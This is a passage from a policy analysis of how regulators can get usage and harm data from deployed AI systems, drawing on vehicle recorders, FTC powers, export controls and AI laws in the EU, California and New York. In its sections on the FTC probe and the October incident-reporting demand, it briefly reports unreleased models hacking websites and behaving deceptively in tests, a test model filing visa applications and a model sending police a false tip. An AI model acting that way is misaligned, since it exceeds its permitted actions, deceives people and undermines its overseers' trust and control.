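The history of event data recorders shows how long it can take to correct a technical requirement once manufacturers have built it into their products. These devices, usually part of the airbag controller, save data such as speed and braking from the seconds before a crash. As NHTSA explained in the Federal Register (2026), manufacturers fit them voluntarily, and federal rules only specify what a recorder must do if a car has one. Even so, NHTSA estimated that 99.5% of light vehicles from the 2021 model year had a compliant recorder.

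In 2006, NHTSA set the minimum recording at five seconds before the crash, with two readings a second. It later found that this was often too short to show what led to crashes at intersections or to cars leaving the road. In 2015, Congress told the agency to study the question and revise the rule. In December 2024, NHTSA raised the minimum to 20 seconds with ten readings a second, starting with cars built in September 2027. After the industry objected, NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) moved the start to September 2028 and phased in the change, giving large manufacturers until September 2031 to comply fully.

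The longer recording can require new hardware as well as new software. A recorder holds recent data in temporary memory and must copy it to permanent storage even if the crash cuts the power. More data takes longer to copy, so the recorder may need larger capacitors to keep it running, and these may not fit on the existing circuit board. A suppliers' association told NHTSA that software has to be ready 18 months before production and that delivery and testing take further periods of 18 months. Advocates for Highway & Auto Safety, a campaign group, replied that most of the work was making minor software changes and adding a small amount of memory.

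Carmakers also warned that they might disable recorders in models they could not redesign in time. They could legally do so because recorders are voluntary, and NHTSA cited this risk as one reason for the delay. A design rule that applies only "if equipped" therefore gives companies some bargaining power over the regulator.

NHTSA estimated that the delay would save the industry between $35.5 million and $89.8 million. Under the original timetable, every new car with a recorder would have had the upgrade from September 2027. Under the new one, manufacturers can leave it out of all their cars in the first year, 75% in the second, 50% in the third and 25% in the fourth. Together, these exemptions cover two and a half years of production, or about 38 million cars at NHTSA's figure of 15.2 million a year. The saving is about $0.93 to $2.36 per car, roughly what NHTSA thinks the upgrade costs.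 It therefore seems to come from upgrades that manufacturers will never make, and those cars will probably keep their five-second recorders until they are scrapped.

NHTSA could not put a value on the data that investigators will lose. The agency may have been right to delay, since having many recorders disabled would have been worse. But the delay shows that when a regulator can calculate a cost but not a benefit, it can easily give the cost more weight.

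Technology is not the main obstacle to recording automation data. According to the NTSB, the European Union has required recorders in all new passenger cars since July 2024, and these recorders must cover accident-avoidance systems such as adaptive cruise control and automatic steering.

### Two mandates that did reach old equipment

Trucking and aviation regulators have gotten recorders installed in vehicles already in service. In 2012, Congress ordered electronic logs for truck drivers, and the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration issued the rule in 2015. Most trucking companies had until December 2017 to install a device that connects to the engine and records driving time, location and miles. The rule was meant to help enforce limits on drivers' hours, which many had been recording on paper.

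The rule let companies that already used an older kind of automatic recorder keep it for two more years. Drivers who need a log on no more than eight days in any 30 can keep paper logs. Drivers of trucks from before the 2000 model year can also use paper, because older engines may lack the electronic connection the device needs.

Cockpit voice recorders on US airliners have generally kept only the last two hours of audio. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight, and the recorder overwrote the audio of the incident before anyone secured it. A month earlier, the Federal Aviation Administration had proposed requiring 25-hour recorders, but only in newly built aircraft. Congress extended the requirement to existing airliners in May 2024 and gave airlines six years to comply. The retrofit requirement excludes smaller aircraft, including most private jets.

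Both mandates fall on the operator, not the manufacturer. Trucking companies and airlines need federal permission to operate, and inspectors can check their equipment, so a retrofit is much easier to enforce on them than on millions of private car owners. Hosted AI services resemble airlines because one company controls the equipment and can change it for everyone. People who have downloaded a model to a home computer are more like private car owners, so a retrofit would be harder to enforce on them.

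The truck exemption also shows that a retrofit may depend on a design choice made decades earlier. Trucks with an electronic engine connection could take a logging device, although manufacturers had added the connection for other reasons. A regulator that doesn't yet know what it wants to measure could require a similar connection at the start and decide later what to attach to it. For an AI product, the equivalent might be a logging function that the company can switch on remotely.

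### Which AI systems can be changed after release?

A hosted service such as ChatGPT is the easiest to retrofit because the company can change the software on its own servers, and the change applies to every user at once. Storing text is cheap. If service A from the earlier example kept all 10 billion of its yearly conversations, at 1,000 tokens each and about four characters per token, it would need around 40 terabytes, which would fit on a few large hard drives. Voice and images would take far more space. The company would also have to protect the data.

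Some business customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the developer deletes prompts and replies as soon as it has processed them. The conversations still pass through the developer's servers, so the obstacle is the contract. The developer could run a classifier on each conversation before deleting it and keep only running totals of all conversations and of those flagged. The totals would give the rate of flagged conversations without keeping their text. But nobody could later measure the classifier's error rates on those conversations or search them for a harm that the classifier didn't cover. If the customer keeps its own logs, a regulator could seek them from the customer.

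Monitoring is harder to add to a model that runs on a phone or in a car, because the developer has to send an update to each device. Some devices will be offline, some owners will refuse the update, and some products will be too old to receive it. Ford's experience also suggests that a working connection is not enough if nobody has decided to send the relevant signal. Devices could count uses and flagged events themselves and send only the totals, but the developer would have to allow for devices that never report, because their owners may use the product differently from the owners of devices that do.

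Monitoring is hardest to add to open-weight models. The downloaded file contains the model's parameters, which don't record anything. Any logging happens in the separate software that runs the model, which the user chooses. A developer can publish a new version with monitoring tools, but it can't recall the old one, and users can leave the tools out. Cloud companies that host open-weight models could still add monitoring, but this would miss people who run the models on private hardware, who may include the users a regulator most wants to know about.

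Monitoring added after release, however good, only collects data from the day it starts. If a company never logged a conversation, a later order can't recover it unless the user kept a copy. This matters most when a regulator wants to compare two periods. Suppose a chatbot company releases a new model in March, reports of self-harm rise in June, and the regulator orders logging in July. The regulator can measure the rate of harmful replies from July onwards, but it can't tell whether the new model raised that rate, because it has no figures from before March.

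### When is it worth building in monitoring from the start?

A legislature that acts early may require the wrong measurements. The five-second recording time was a reasonable choice in 2006 but turned out to be too short. A chatbot law written around single offensive replies might have missed harm that builds up over a long conversation. A legislature that waits will know more about what to measure, but will have less chance of getting those measurements from products already in use.

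A simple rule captures part of this tradeoff. Build monitoring in before release if

B < p(R + sL)

where:

- B is the cost of building it in before release.
- p is the probability that somebody will later need the data.
- R is the cost of a retrofit.
- s is the share of use that the retrofit can't reach.
- L is the loss to society if the data are needed and none exist, for example because a dangerous fault goes unnoticed for longer.

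The right-hand side is the expected cost of waiting. Suppose B is $2 million, R is $10 million, s is 0.4 and L is $20 million. If the data are needed, waiting costs $10 million for the retrofit plus 0.4 × $20 million for the data the retrofit can't recover, or $18 million in all. With a 30% chance of needing the data, the expected cost of waiting is $5.4 million, so building early is better. With a 10% chance, the expected cost is $1.8 million, so waiting is slightly better. The break-even probability is 2 ÷ 18, or about 11%.

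These figures are invented, and the rule also depends on several assumptions that may be wrong.

This calculation assumes that equipment built early will record the right data. If the probability of that is only q, the expected benefit of building early falls to pq(R + sL). At p = 0.3, building early is still worthwhile if q is above about 37%. Raw logs with times and version numbers are more likely to meet this threshold than a fixed list of indicators, because researchers can later use them to answer questions nobody had thought of at release.

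The rule also assumes that the regulator would always order a retrofit. Suppose the product has few users and L is only $1 million. Under the formula, waiting costs $10.4 million, so building early is the better choice at p = 0.3. But a sensible regulator would accept the loss rather than order a $10 million retrofit to recover data worth less than $1 million, so the real cost of waiting is at most L. With that correction, the expected cost of waiting is $0.3 million, and the small company should not have to spend $2 million on building early. This is a good argument for exempting products with little use.

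Open-weight models need the same correction. If a retrofit would reach almost nobody, s is close to 1 and the retrofit isn't worth attempting. The cost of waiting is then the full $20 million, and the break-even probability falls to 10%. But if users can remove the monitoring, adding it early is worth much less than the formula implies. For these models, it may make more sense to put the duty on hosts.

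For hosted services, s must include past conversations as well as users the retrofit can't reach. Suppose logging costs $0.2 million before or after release, but 40% of the relevant conversations happen before anyone requests them. Waiting then costs $8.2 million if the data are needed, so building early pays off if the probability of needing them is above about 2.4%. There can therefore be a strong case for early logging even when a service is easy to retrofit.

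Estimating p is hard because regulators often learn about a danger from the same monitoring they are deciding whether to require. NHTSA's database contains few crashes from manufacturers that don't detect them. The agency would be wrong to treat those low counts as evidence that better equipment is unnecessary, because poor detection keeps the counts low. Waiting is more reasonable when regulators can get evidence from other sources, such as hospital records or independent tests.

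The company pays B and R, but the public bears most of L. If the company ignores L, it will build early only when B is less than pR, which in the example means when p is above 20%. Between 11% and 20%, building early is better for society but not for the company. If the company also expects never to be forced to retrofit, as a carmaker can under current US law, it has no financial reason to build early at any probability, unless the data are useful to its own engineers.

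This gap is the main economic case for a mandate, and it is strongest for inexpensive, general-purpose recording in widely used products. The case for prescribing detailed harm measures before release is weaker because the chance of choosing the wrong ones is higher. Raw logging is not always the better choice either, because keeping millions of private conversations exposes users to leaks and misuse, and B should include that cost. In the example with a 30% chance of needing the data, a privacy cost of more than $3.4 million would make waiting the better option.

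## What can US agencies demand from AI developers under existing general powers?

A US agency that now wants usage and harm data on the chatbots most people use has to rely on powers Congress granted for other purposes, mainly consumer protection, national defence and export control. Congress has given no agency a power over chatbots in general like FDA's over medical devices or NHTSA's over cars, and these chatbots are already in use, so it is too late to build in logging before their release.

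*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), a survey of these powers for the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, broadly concluded that the government could not track and license the most advanced models, and the hardware behind them, without a new statute. Some of the powers are better suited to the more modest aim of getting data about released models. Since the survey, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has sent AI companies several rounds of demands, a reporting scheme under the Defense Production Act has ended, and the Commerce Department has used export controls to take two models off the market.

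### Special reports to the FTC

The FTC enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act also lets it order companies to file "annual or special" reports and to answer written questions about their business. *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* (Lennett, 2025) explains that the agency can use these orders for broad studies without pursuing a specific enforcement action.

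The FTC says its commissioners voted 3–0 in September 2025 to send such orders to seven companies: Alphabet, Character Technologies (maker of Character.AI), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak had called for the study after reports that employees of chatbot companies might have warned their employers that the companies were not doing enough to protect young users.

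The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* covers any generative AI product that can simulate human-like communication, for example by offering emotional support, advice or entertainment. This definition is broad enough to include a general assistant such as ChatGPT. Each company that received the order had 45 days to respond, and one of its officials had to swear to the response.

The FTC asked for the number of registered and unregistered users and of daily and monthly active users, for every month since January 2022 and separately for each age group. It also asked for the median, 75th percentile and 95th percentile for sessions per user per day, minutes per session, and total minutes per day and month.

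On harm, it asked for:

- how the company looks for negative effects after release, whether by classifiers, human review or complaints;
- every output that the company had associated with a negative effect, with the date, the user's age group and what the company did about it;
- monthly counts of complaints about outputs, by topic and age group;
- the number of complaints indicating that a minor had suffered, or might suffer, a negative effect;
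- all research the company knew of and had obtained on links between the product and such effects.

The FTC's order went much further than eSafety's notices to the four companion apps, and it should let the FTC calculate rates such as monthly complaints about self-harm per million teenage users. The order defines a user as someone in the United States, so the complaints and user numbers should cover roughly the same population, unlike the Australian figures.

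The FTC could not calculate a rate per conversation from the same answers, because it asked for medians and percentiles rather than totals. If five users have 1, 1, 2, 3 and 23 sessions in a day, the median is 2. Multiplying that by five users gives 10 sessions, but the real total is 30. The higher percentiles show that some people use the product heavily, but they don't give the total either. A follow-up order could fix this with one extra question asking for the total.

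Differences between the companies' own records are harder to fix. Each company could sort complaints into the categories it already used and had to list only the harmful outputs it had already identified, so a company that had never looked for outputs related to self-harm would have few to list.

### Could a special order require new data?

In the 2025 study, the FTC asked only for information in a company's "possession, custody, or control", so companies had no duty to start measuring harm. A company that could not answer a question fully had to supply what it had and explain the gap. Within 14 days, it also had to identify any questions it lacked the information to answer fully, and name whoever held the missing information. These explanations could show the FTC which companies don't measure harm at all, and where a hosting company or another developer has the data instead.

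The statute seems to allow more than the FTC asked for, because it covers annual as well as one-off reports. For decades the FTC ordered the major cigarette companies to report their yearly sales and advertising spending. In the 1970s it also made about 450 large manufacturers report their finances by line of business, in categories that many of them did not use in their own accounts. A federal appeals court upheld that programme in 1978.

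The FTC could therefore use an annual order under Section 6(b) to ask chatbot companies for their total conversations in each month of the coming year. This would use Section 6(b) as a reporting power, and a company that had never counted its conversations would have to start. That seems a modest step beyond asking manufacturers to rearrange their accounts. An order to run a new self-harm classifier over every conversation, or to follow up with users after they log off, looks more like a study order, and the FTC would have a much weaker case if a company challenged it.

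The penalty for failing to file is also small. Starting 30 days after the FTC gives notice of the default, the company owes less than $1,000 a day, a small fraction of the maximum under the crash-reporting order. The FTC can ask a court to order compliance, which matters more to a large company but takes time.

Publication can take even longer. By early December 2026, nearly 15 months after the chatbot orders, the FTC had apparently published no findings from them. Its staff report on partnerships between AI developers and large cloud providers (FTC, 2025) came out in January 2025, about a year after it ordered companies to supply the information. An earlier study of social media and video streaming took nearly four years. The FTC can use the answers internally in the meantime. However, it can publish confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymous form, so outsiders may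 never see a rate for each company.

### Investigative demands and testimony

When the FTC suspects a violation, it can send a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena that can require documents, written answers or testimony. On 14 October 2026, it sent demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, each more than 50 pages long. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency wanted documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The demands followed several incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests.

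Twelve days later the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An FTC spokesperson told Curi (2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*) that people at other AI companies received similar demands. Anthropic has told investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design.

The FTC could use these demands to get company records, such as user numbers or internal estimates of harm, as long as they were relevant to a possible violation. It could also use testimony to establish who decided not to measure something and why. But an executive can't testify to a harm rate that nobody has calculated, and the FTC has no comparable figures from competitors it isn't investigating.

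The law behind the investigation gives companies one reason to measure, because the FTC expects them to have a reasonable basis for factual claims in their advertising. If a developer advertises that its chatbot is safe for teenagers, the FTC can ask for the evidence, and having none would be a problem. A developer can avoid this by not making the claim, much as the maker of a companion app can stay outside the FDA's control by not calling it a treatment.

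### Consent orders

The FTC has more power over a company once it has brought a case against that company. Most such cases end in a consent order, a settlement in which the company accepts legally binding terms, usually without admitting that it broke the law. These orders commonly last 20 years. The company must create specified records throughout that time, keep each for five years, and report on its compliance. Each violation of the order can bring a civil penalty of more than $50,000.

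The Rite Aid settlement shows what such an order can require when a company has not measured how well its system works. The pharmacy chain had used facial recognition to spot suspected shoplifters. In December 2023 the FTC alleged that the system had wrongly flagged customers, and that the company had not tested its accuracy after installing it or tracked how often it produced false matches. The settlement barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years. It also required a monitoring programme, including regular testing, for any similar biometric system the company used later.

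The FTC treated the failure to measure an error rate as part of the unlawful conduct and required measurement as part of the remedy. A similar order could require a chatbot company to log which model version produced each reply, test its self-harm classifier on random samples, and report how many conversations per million were flagged. It could also require a study or a change to the product. A consent order can combine all five powers a regulator might need over a single company.

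To get a consent order, the FTC needs a case strong enough to make the company settle, and the order's terms must be reasonably related to the alleged violation. The process can take years, and the order binds only that company. If Character.AI had to report a self-harm rate and Nomi did not, the FTC could see whether Character.AI was improving, but not which service was safer.

### The Defense Production Act

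The Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, lets the president influence industry in the interests of national defence, which Congress has gradually widened to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Section 705 lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". Bullock and colleagues explain that the president has delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which has mostly used it to survey industries that matter to defence. The department last surveyed the AI industry in 1994.

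President Biden revived that use in October 2023 with an executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). It told the Commerce Department to require ongoing reports from companies developing the most powerful general-purpose models. The companies had to describe how they trained and protected the models, who held the model weights (the trained parameters), and how the models had performed in red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Bullock and colleagues found that Commerce was collecting reports by late January 2024 but had published almost nothing about what it required.

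In September 2024 Commerce proposed a regulation to make the reports quarterly. A company would have had to notify the department if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 computing operations or acquiring a very large computing cluster, or planned to do either within six months. Commerce would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had issued a final rule, and the scheme ended.

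The scheme would have produced little monitoring data even if it had survived, because its main topics all concerned work done before release. Commerce included a general category for other information on safety and reliability, which it might have used to ask about failures in use. But it proposed no regular count of users, conversations or harms.

Section 705 is broader than the proposal. It covers requiring reports and "the keeping of such records", so it includes the power to require retention as well as to obtain records and reports. Of the general powers discussed here, it comes closest to letting an agency require a whole industry to start keeping logs.

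Commerce can demand only information that helps the government carry out the Act. It could make a good case for demanding counts of attempts to use a model in cyberattacks on power stations, but it would struggle to justify collecting figures on teenagers and self-harm. The Act also restricts disclosure of confidential information that companies supply, so the public might see little of the data.

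The power may no longer be in force. As of 2024, the Act was due to expire in September 2025, so a new survey would depend on Congress having renewed it. By its own wording, section 705 continues for two years after the Act expires, but the expiry clause also covers section 705, so a company that received an order during those two years would have grounds to dispute it.

### Export controls and other leverage

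Export rules require a licence to send some goods, software and data abroad. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used these rules to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that such interventions amount to a licensing system.

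Under these rules, Commerce can attach conditions to a licence, including a duty to report, but it has no general power to demand monitoring data. Exporters must also keep records of controlled transactions for five years. A developer whose best products have been off the market for 19 days would probably agree to a good deal of reporting to get them back. Cruise similarly agreed to report its mileage when it settled with NHTSA.

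Export licensing gives agencies strong leverage, but it is poorly suited to collecting monitoring data. A licence condition has to serve national security or foreign policy, so it fits data on foreign users or attempted cyberattacks much better than data on harm to Americans in the US. Export rules also generally exclude published software, which would put most open-weight models out of reach. If an agency gets data through a private agreement rather than a published rule, other companies may not have to report the same figures, or even know what those figures are.

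The survey by Bullock and colleagues includes two other sources of leverage. One is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president declare an emergency over a foreign threat, then regulate certain transactions in which foreigners have an interest and require people to keep records of them. The Commerce Department relied on this law in January 2024 when it proposed requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large AI models. That proposal concerned training, and the law would be a poor basis for monitoring domestic use.

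Federal contracts are more flexible. A department that buys a chatbot for its staff could require the developer to log every conversation and report errors per thousand tasks. The developer would have to collect new data, and other customers might benefit if it built the same monitoring tools into its standard product. But the data would describe civil servants at work, who are unlikely to use the chatbot the way a lonely teenager does.

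### Pre-release testing and the White House accord

An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework to give the government early access to advanced models. The administration reviewed the resulting framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in early August. According to Goryachev's *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (2026), companies can submit a model for government testing up to 30 days before public release. The administration did not publish the framework's text. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked it to in September, and The Information reported in November that it was still refusing to release information.

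Testing before release can't show how often a product harms people in use, but it could provide a baseline for later monitoring. If a model gave harmful replies in 2% of difficult test conversations, and logs later showed a rate of 6% in similar conversations, the difference would suggest that something had changed or that the tests were unrealistic. To make that comparison, the government would need access to the logs, which don't exist until after the testing period ends.

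The White House accord covers more of a model's life cycle. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it on 29 September 2026. The companies promised four layers of protection, which the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists as safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight.

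On 3 December the companies agreed to deadlines. By 31 December 2026 each must have an internal team and an external auditor monitoring the safety of its models, according to Faisal (2026) in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Standards for the controls and board reviews follow in January 2027, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. There is no penalty for missing a deadline.

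The monitoring teams and auditors may well examine deployed systems, and an auditor might ask for a harm rate that the company had never calculated. But none of the four layers commits the company to sending usage counts to an agency. An auditor hired by the company would normally report to the company, and two auditors might measure different things.

The accord might still have some legal effect through the FTC, which can treat a broken public promise as deceptive if it misleads consumers about something that matters to them. A company that publicly promised an independent audit and then skipped it would risk an FTC deception claim. On this basis, the FTC could enforce only what the company had promised, so an agency that wanted harm rates would first need the accord to include a promise to report them.

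### The October incident-reporting demand

The administration has also demanded incident reports. On 9 October 2026 the leaders of its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, announced that companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) printed their full statement, which called this process "not optional". Anthropic had just disclosed that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications to the State Department, one in May and 19 in August. Separately, police in Philadelphia said an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a murder.

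The task force named no penalty and cited no statute that gave it this power. It pointed to its security responsibilities and to an agreement with the companies. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the demand a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI developers. The companies may well comply, since the FTC's chairman helps lead the task force and Commerce has already shown that it can take a model off the market. But a company that refused the officials' request would not be breaking a reporting rule.

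The demand also applies only once the developer knows of an incident. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, about four months after the first visa application, so neither a duty to disclose immediately nor a better reporting channel could have produced an earlier report. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of the task force's leaders is building a system to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). Like the crash-reporting order, it would collect incidents but not data on how much the models were used. The task force has until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI, and it discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

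### Which powers could produce the data now?

| Power | Existing usage counts | New records | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC special orders | Yes | Probably simple counts, through annual reports | Small penalties; doubtful for new research |
| FTC investigative demands | Yes | No | Must concern a possible violation |
| FTC consent orders | Yes | Yes | One company, after a case |
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | Yes, if in force | Yes, if in force | Must serve national defence |
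| Export licences | As a condition | As a condition | Exports only; most open-weight models excluded |
| Federal contracts | As a term | As a term | Mostly government use |
| Framework and accord | If the company agrees | If the company agrees | No penalty |

The FTC's special orders are the best way to get usage counts that already exist. The FTC has asked seven companies for monthly users by age group, and section 6(b) would also allow it to ask for total conversations. It could send the same questions to companies it left out in 2025, such as Anthropic, Chai and Nomi, if they do enough business in the United States. If the FTC again set a 45-day deadline, responses to an order served in mid-December 2026 would be due by the end of January.

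New records are much harder to get. A consent order can require almost any relevant measurement, but only from a company the FTC has already caught doing something wrong. Section 705 could reach a whole industry, though only for defence purposes. An annual FTC order would be the most practical way to make many chatbot companies count the same thing, if the FTC asked for simple totals and specified what counts as a conversation.

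No general power lets an agency order an industry-wide study of what happens to chatbot users after a conversation ends. The FDA could order a study of this kind for a chatbot that legally counts as a medical device, but most chatbots do not. An agency could use its general powers to learn how many users a company had and how many conversations the company had flagged for self-harm. To find out how many of those users were injured, the agency would need the company's cooperation, a case against the company, or a new law.

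## What monitoring and reporting do AI-specific laws and bills require?

Several legislatures have written laws specifically for AI, so regulators there don't have to rely only on powers designed for other purposes. Most of the laws and bills below require reports of individual incidents, and the American ones mainly concern catastrophes. None requires companies to report harms per unit of use. The EU's AI Act also requires some systems to log their own use, but that duty won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

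### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act's most detailed monitoring duties apply to high-risk systems. These are mainly systems for sensitive purposes that the Act lists, such as screening job applicants or scoring credit, and AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. A companion chatbot would usually fall outside both groups. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name.

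Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. This is a design power, since a provider can't lawfully sell a high-risk system that lacks a recording function. The Act mostly leaves providers and standards bodies to decide which events to record, but it is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who checked the result. An investigator could calculate exposure by counting the searches or hours in these logs, although the Act doesn't require anyone to do so.

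Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Six months may be too short for harms that take time to surface. If a recruiter's system rejects an applicant in January and she first suspects discrimination in August, the recruiter and the system's provider may have lawfully deleted the log, unless another law required them to keep it.

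Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system and to tell the provider and the authorities immediately if they identify a serious incident, so providers would at least learn of the most serious problems that deployers find.

Article 72 requires each provider to run a post-market monitoring system that "actively and systematically" collects and analyses data on performance for as long as the product is in use. A provider that only waited for complaints would not comply, so this duty avoids the main weakness of a notice trigger. But each provider writes its own monitoring plan, so two makers of hiring software could both comply and produce error rates that can't be compared. The results stay with the company unless an authority asks for them.

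Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. The provider must report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within 10 days for a death and two days for a major infrastructure disruption. National authorities can also demand documents and any logs the provider controls. Fines for breaking the main duties for high-risk systems can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and the higher limit applies to large companies.

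None of this applies yet because the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties days before most of them were due to begin. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses on the Act's list and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly, so the delay will exempt more systems. For example, a company could release hiring software in November 2027 without a recording function and might never have to add one.

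### The largest general-purpose models

The duties that do apply in the EU cover general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American laws described below. These models should include the ones behind ChatGPT, so the duties can cover the chatbots that the high-risk rules miss.

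Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, and keep it secure. The provider must also track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The article does not require usage logs or usage figures. These duties began on 2 August 2025, though providers of models released before then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

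The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, adds detail to the Act's requirements. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Measure 3.5 requires signatories to monitor their models after release. The Code suggests methods such as privacy-preserving logging and collecting user feedback, but lets each company choose.

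Under Commitment 9, companies must report a major infrastructure failure within two days, a death within 10, and serious harm to someone's physical or mental health within 15. The report must also describe any related patterns the company found in its monitoring, such as total numbers of near misses. Of the requirements in the laws and codes compared here, this comes closest to requiring data beyond the incident itself. But the company has to report only patterns it has already detected, and it doesn't have to say how many conversations they came from.

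Under Article 91, the Commission can demand a provider's documentation and any additional information it needs to assess whether the provider is complying. The Commission could reasonably ask OpenAI how many Europeans use ChatGPT, because a provider can hardly assess a risk across the EU without knowing how many people face it. The Act also lists the number of registered users among the criteria for deciding that a model poses systemic risk. But Article 91 mainly covers existing records, so it would be a weaker basis for ordering a company to measure something new, and it does not require regular reporting.

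### Catastrophes in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations, which it calls frontier developers, and puts extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

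Few events qualify as critical safety incidents under the law. Theft of a model's weights, tampering with them, or loss of control over the model qualifies if someone is hurt as a result. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also qualifies, which means a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer can also trigger a report if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in separate conversations, the developer would probably have nothing to report, because no single incident would be large enough.

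New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar but gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The two states also differ on how sure a developer must be that an incident has occurred before it has to report it. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that New York's duty begins once a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred, while California's begins only when one has definitely occurred. New York's wording gives a company less room to delay while it investigates. The developer can file an amended report if early information proves wrong or incomplete, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's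 *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The incident reports require little information. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, an article for insurance professionals, lists the required contents: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Neither state requires developers to report how many people were using the model at the time. New York's new office within the Department of Financial Services can make rules, so it might require more later.

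MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* also notes that New York's final law omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts, which were ways of checking what companies report. California protects certain employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks, which could matter if a company fails to report an incident that its staff know about.

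California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act had maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones when Governor Hochul signed it in December, according to eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*.

### California's count of crisis referrals

Another California law, SB 243, is much more relevant to the self-harm question. Enacted in October 2025, it covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It has no computing threshold and applies to anyone who offers such a chatbot to Californians. A company like Chub AI, which relies on other developers' models, could therefore have duties under SB 243 even though SB 53 would not cover it.

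An operator must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to a crisis service. From 1 July 2027, it must also tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many referrals it made in the previous calendar year. The office will publish the data.

This reporting power forces companies to keep count, because an operator can file an accurate figure for 2026 in the summer of 2027 only if it has been counting since January 2026. eSafety's backward-looking notices could not force companies to do this.

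The figure will be hard to interpret, because it counts referrals without showing how many users expressed suicidal thoughts. Suppose two companion apps each have 1,000 such users in a year. The first detects 900 of them and refers each one once, while the second detects and refers only 200. The safer app would look worse because it would report more referrals.

Dividing by all users wouldn't solve this. If the first app has a million users and the second has 100,000, their referral rates are 0.9 and 2 per 1,000, and the second app looks either more dangerous or more attentive. The useful denominator is the number of users who needed a referral, which gives 90% for the first app and 20% for the second. To estimate that number, the state would need to know how many cases each app misses. SB 243 requires operators to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts, but it doesn't require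 them to report the methods' error rates or even how many users they have.

Referral counts also measure the company's response, not what happened to users. A count could include 30 referrals to one person in a year and miss someone who hurt themselves without triggering a referral.

People injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. That should encourage operators to make referrals, but it does little to help the state check their counts.

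### Proposals in Congress

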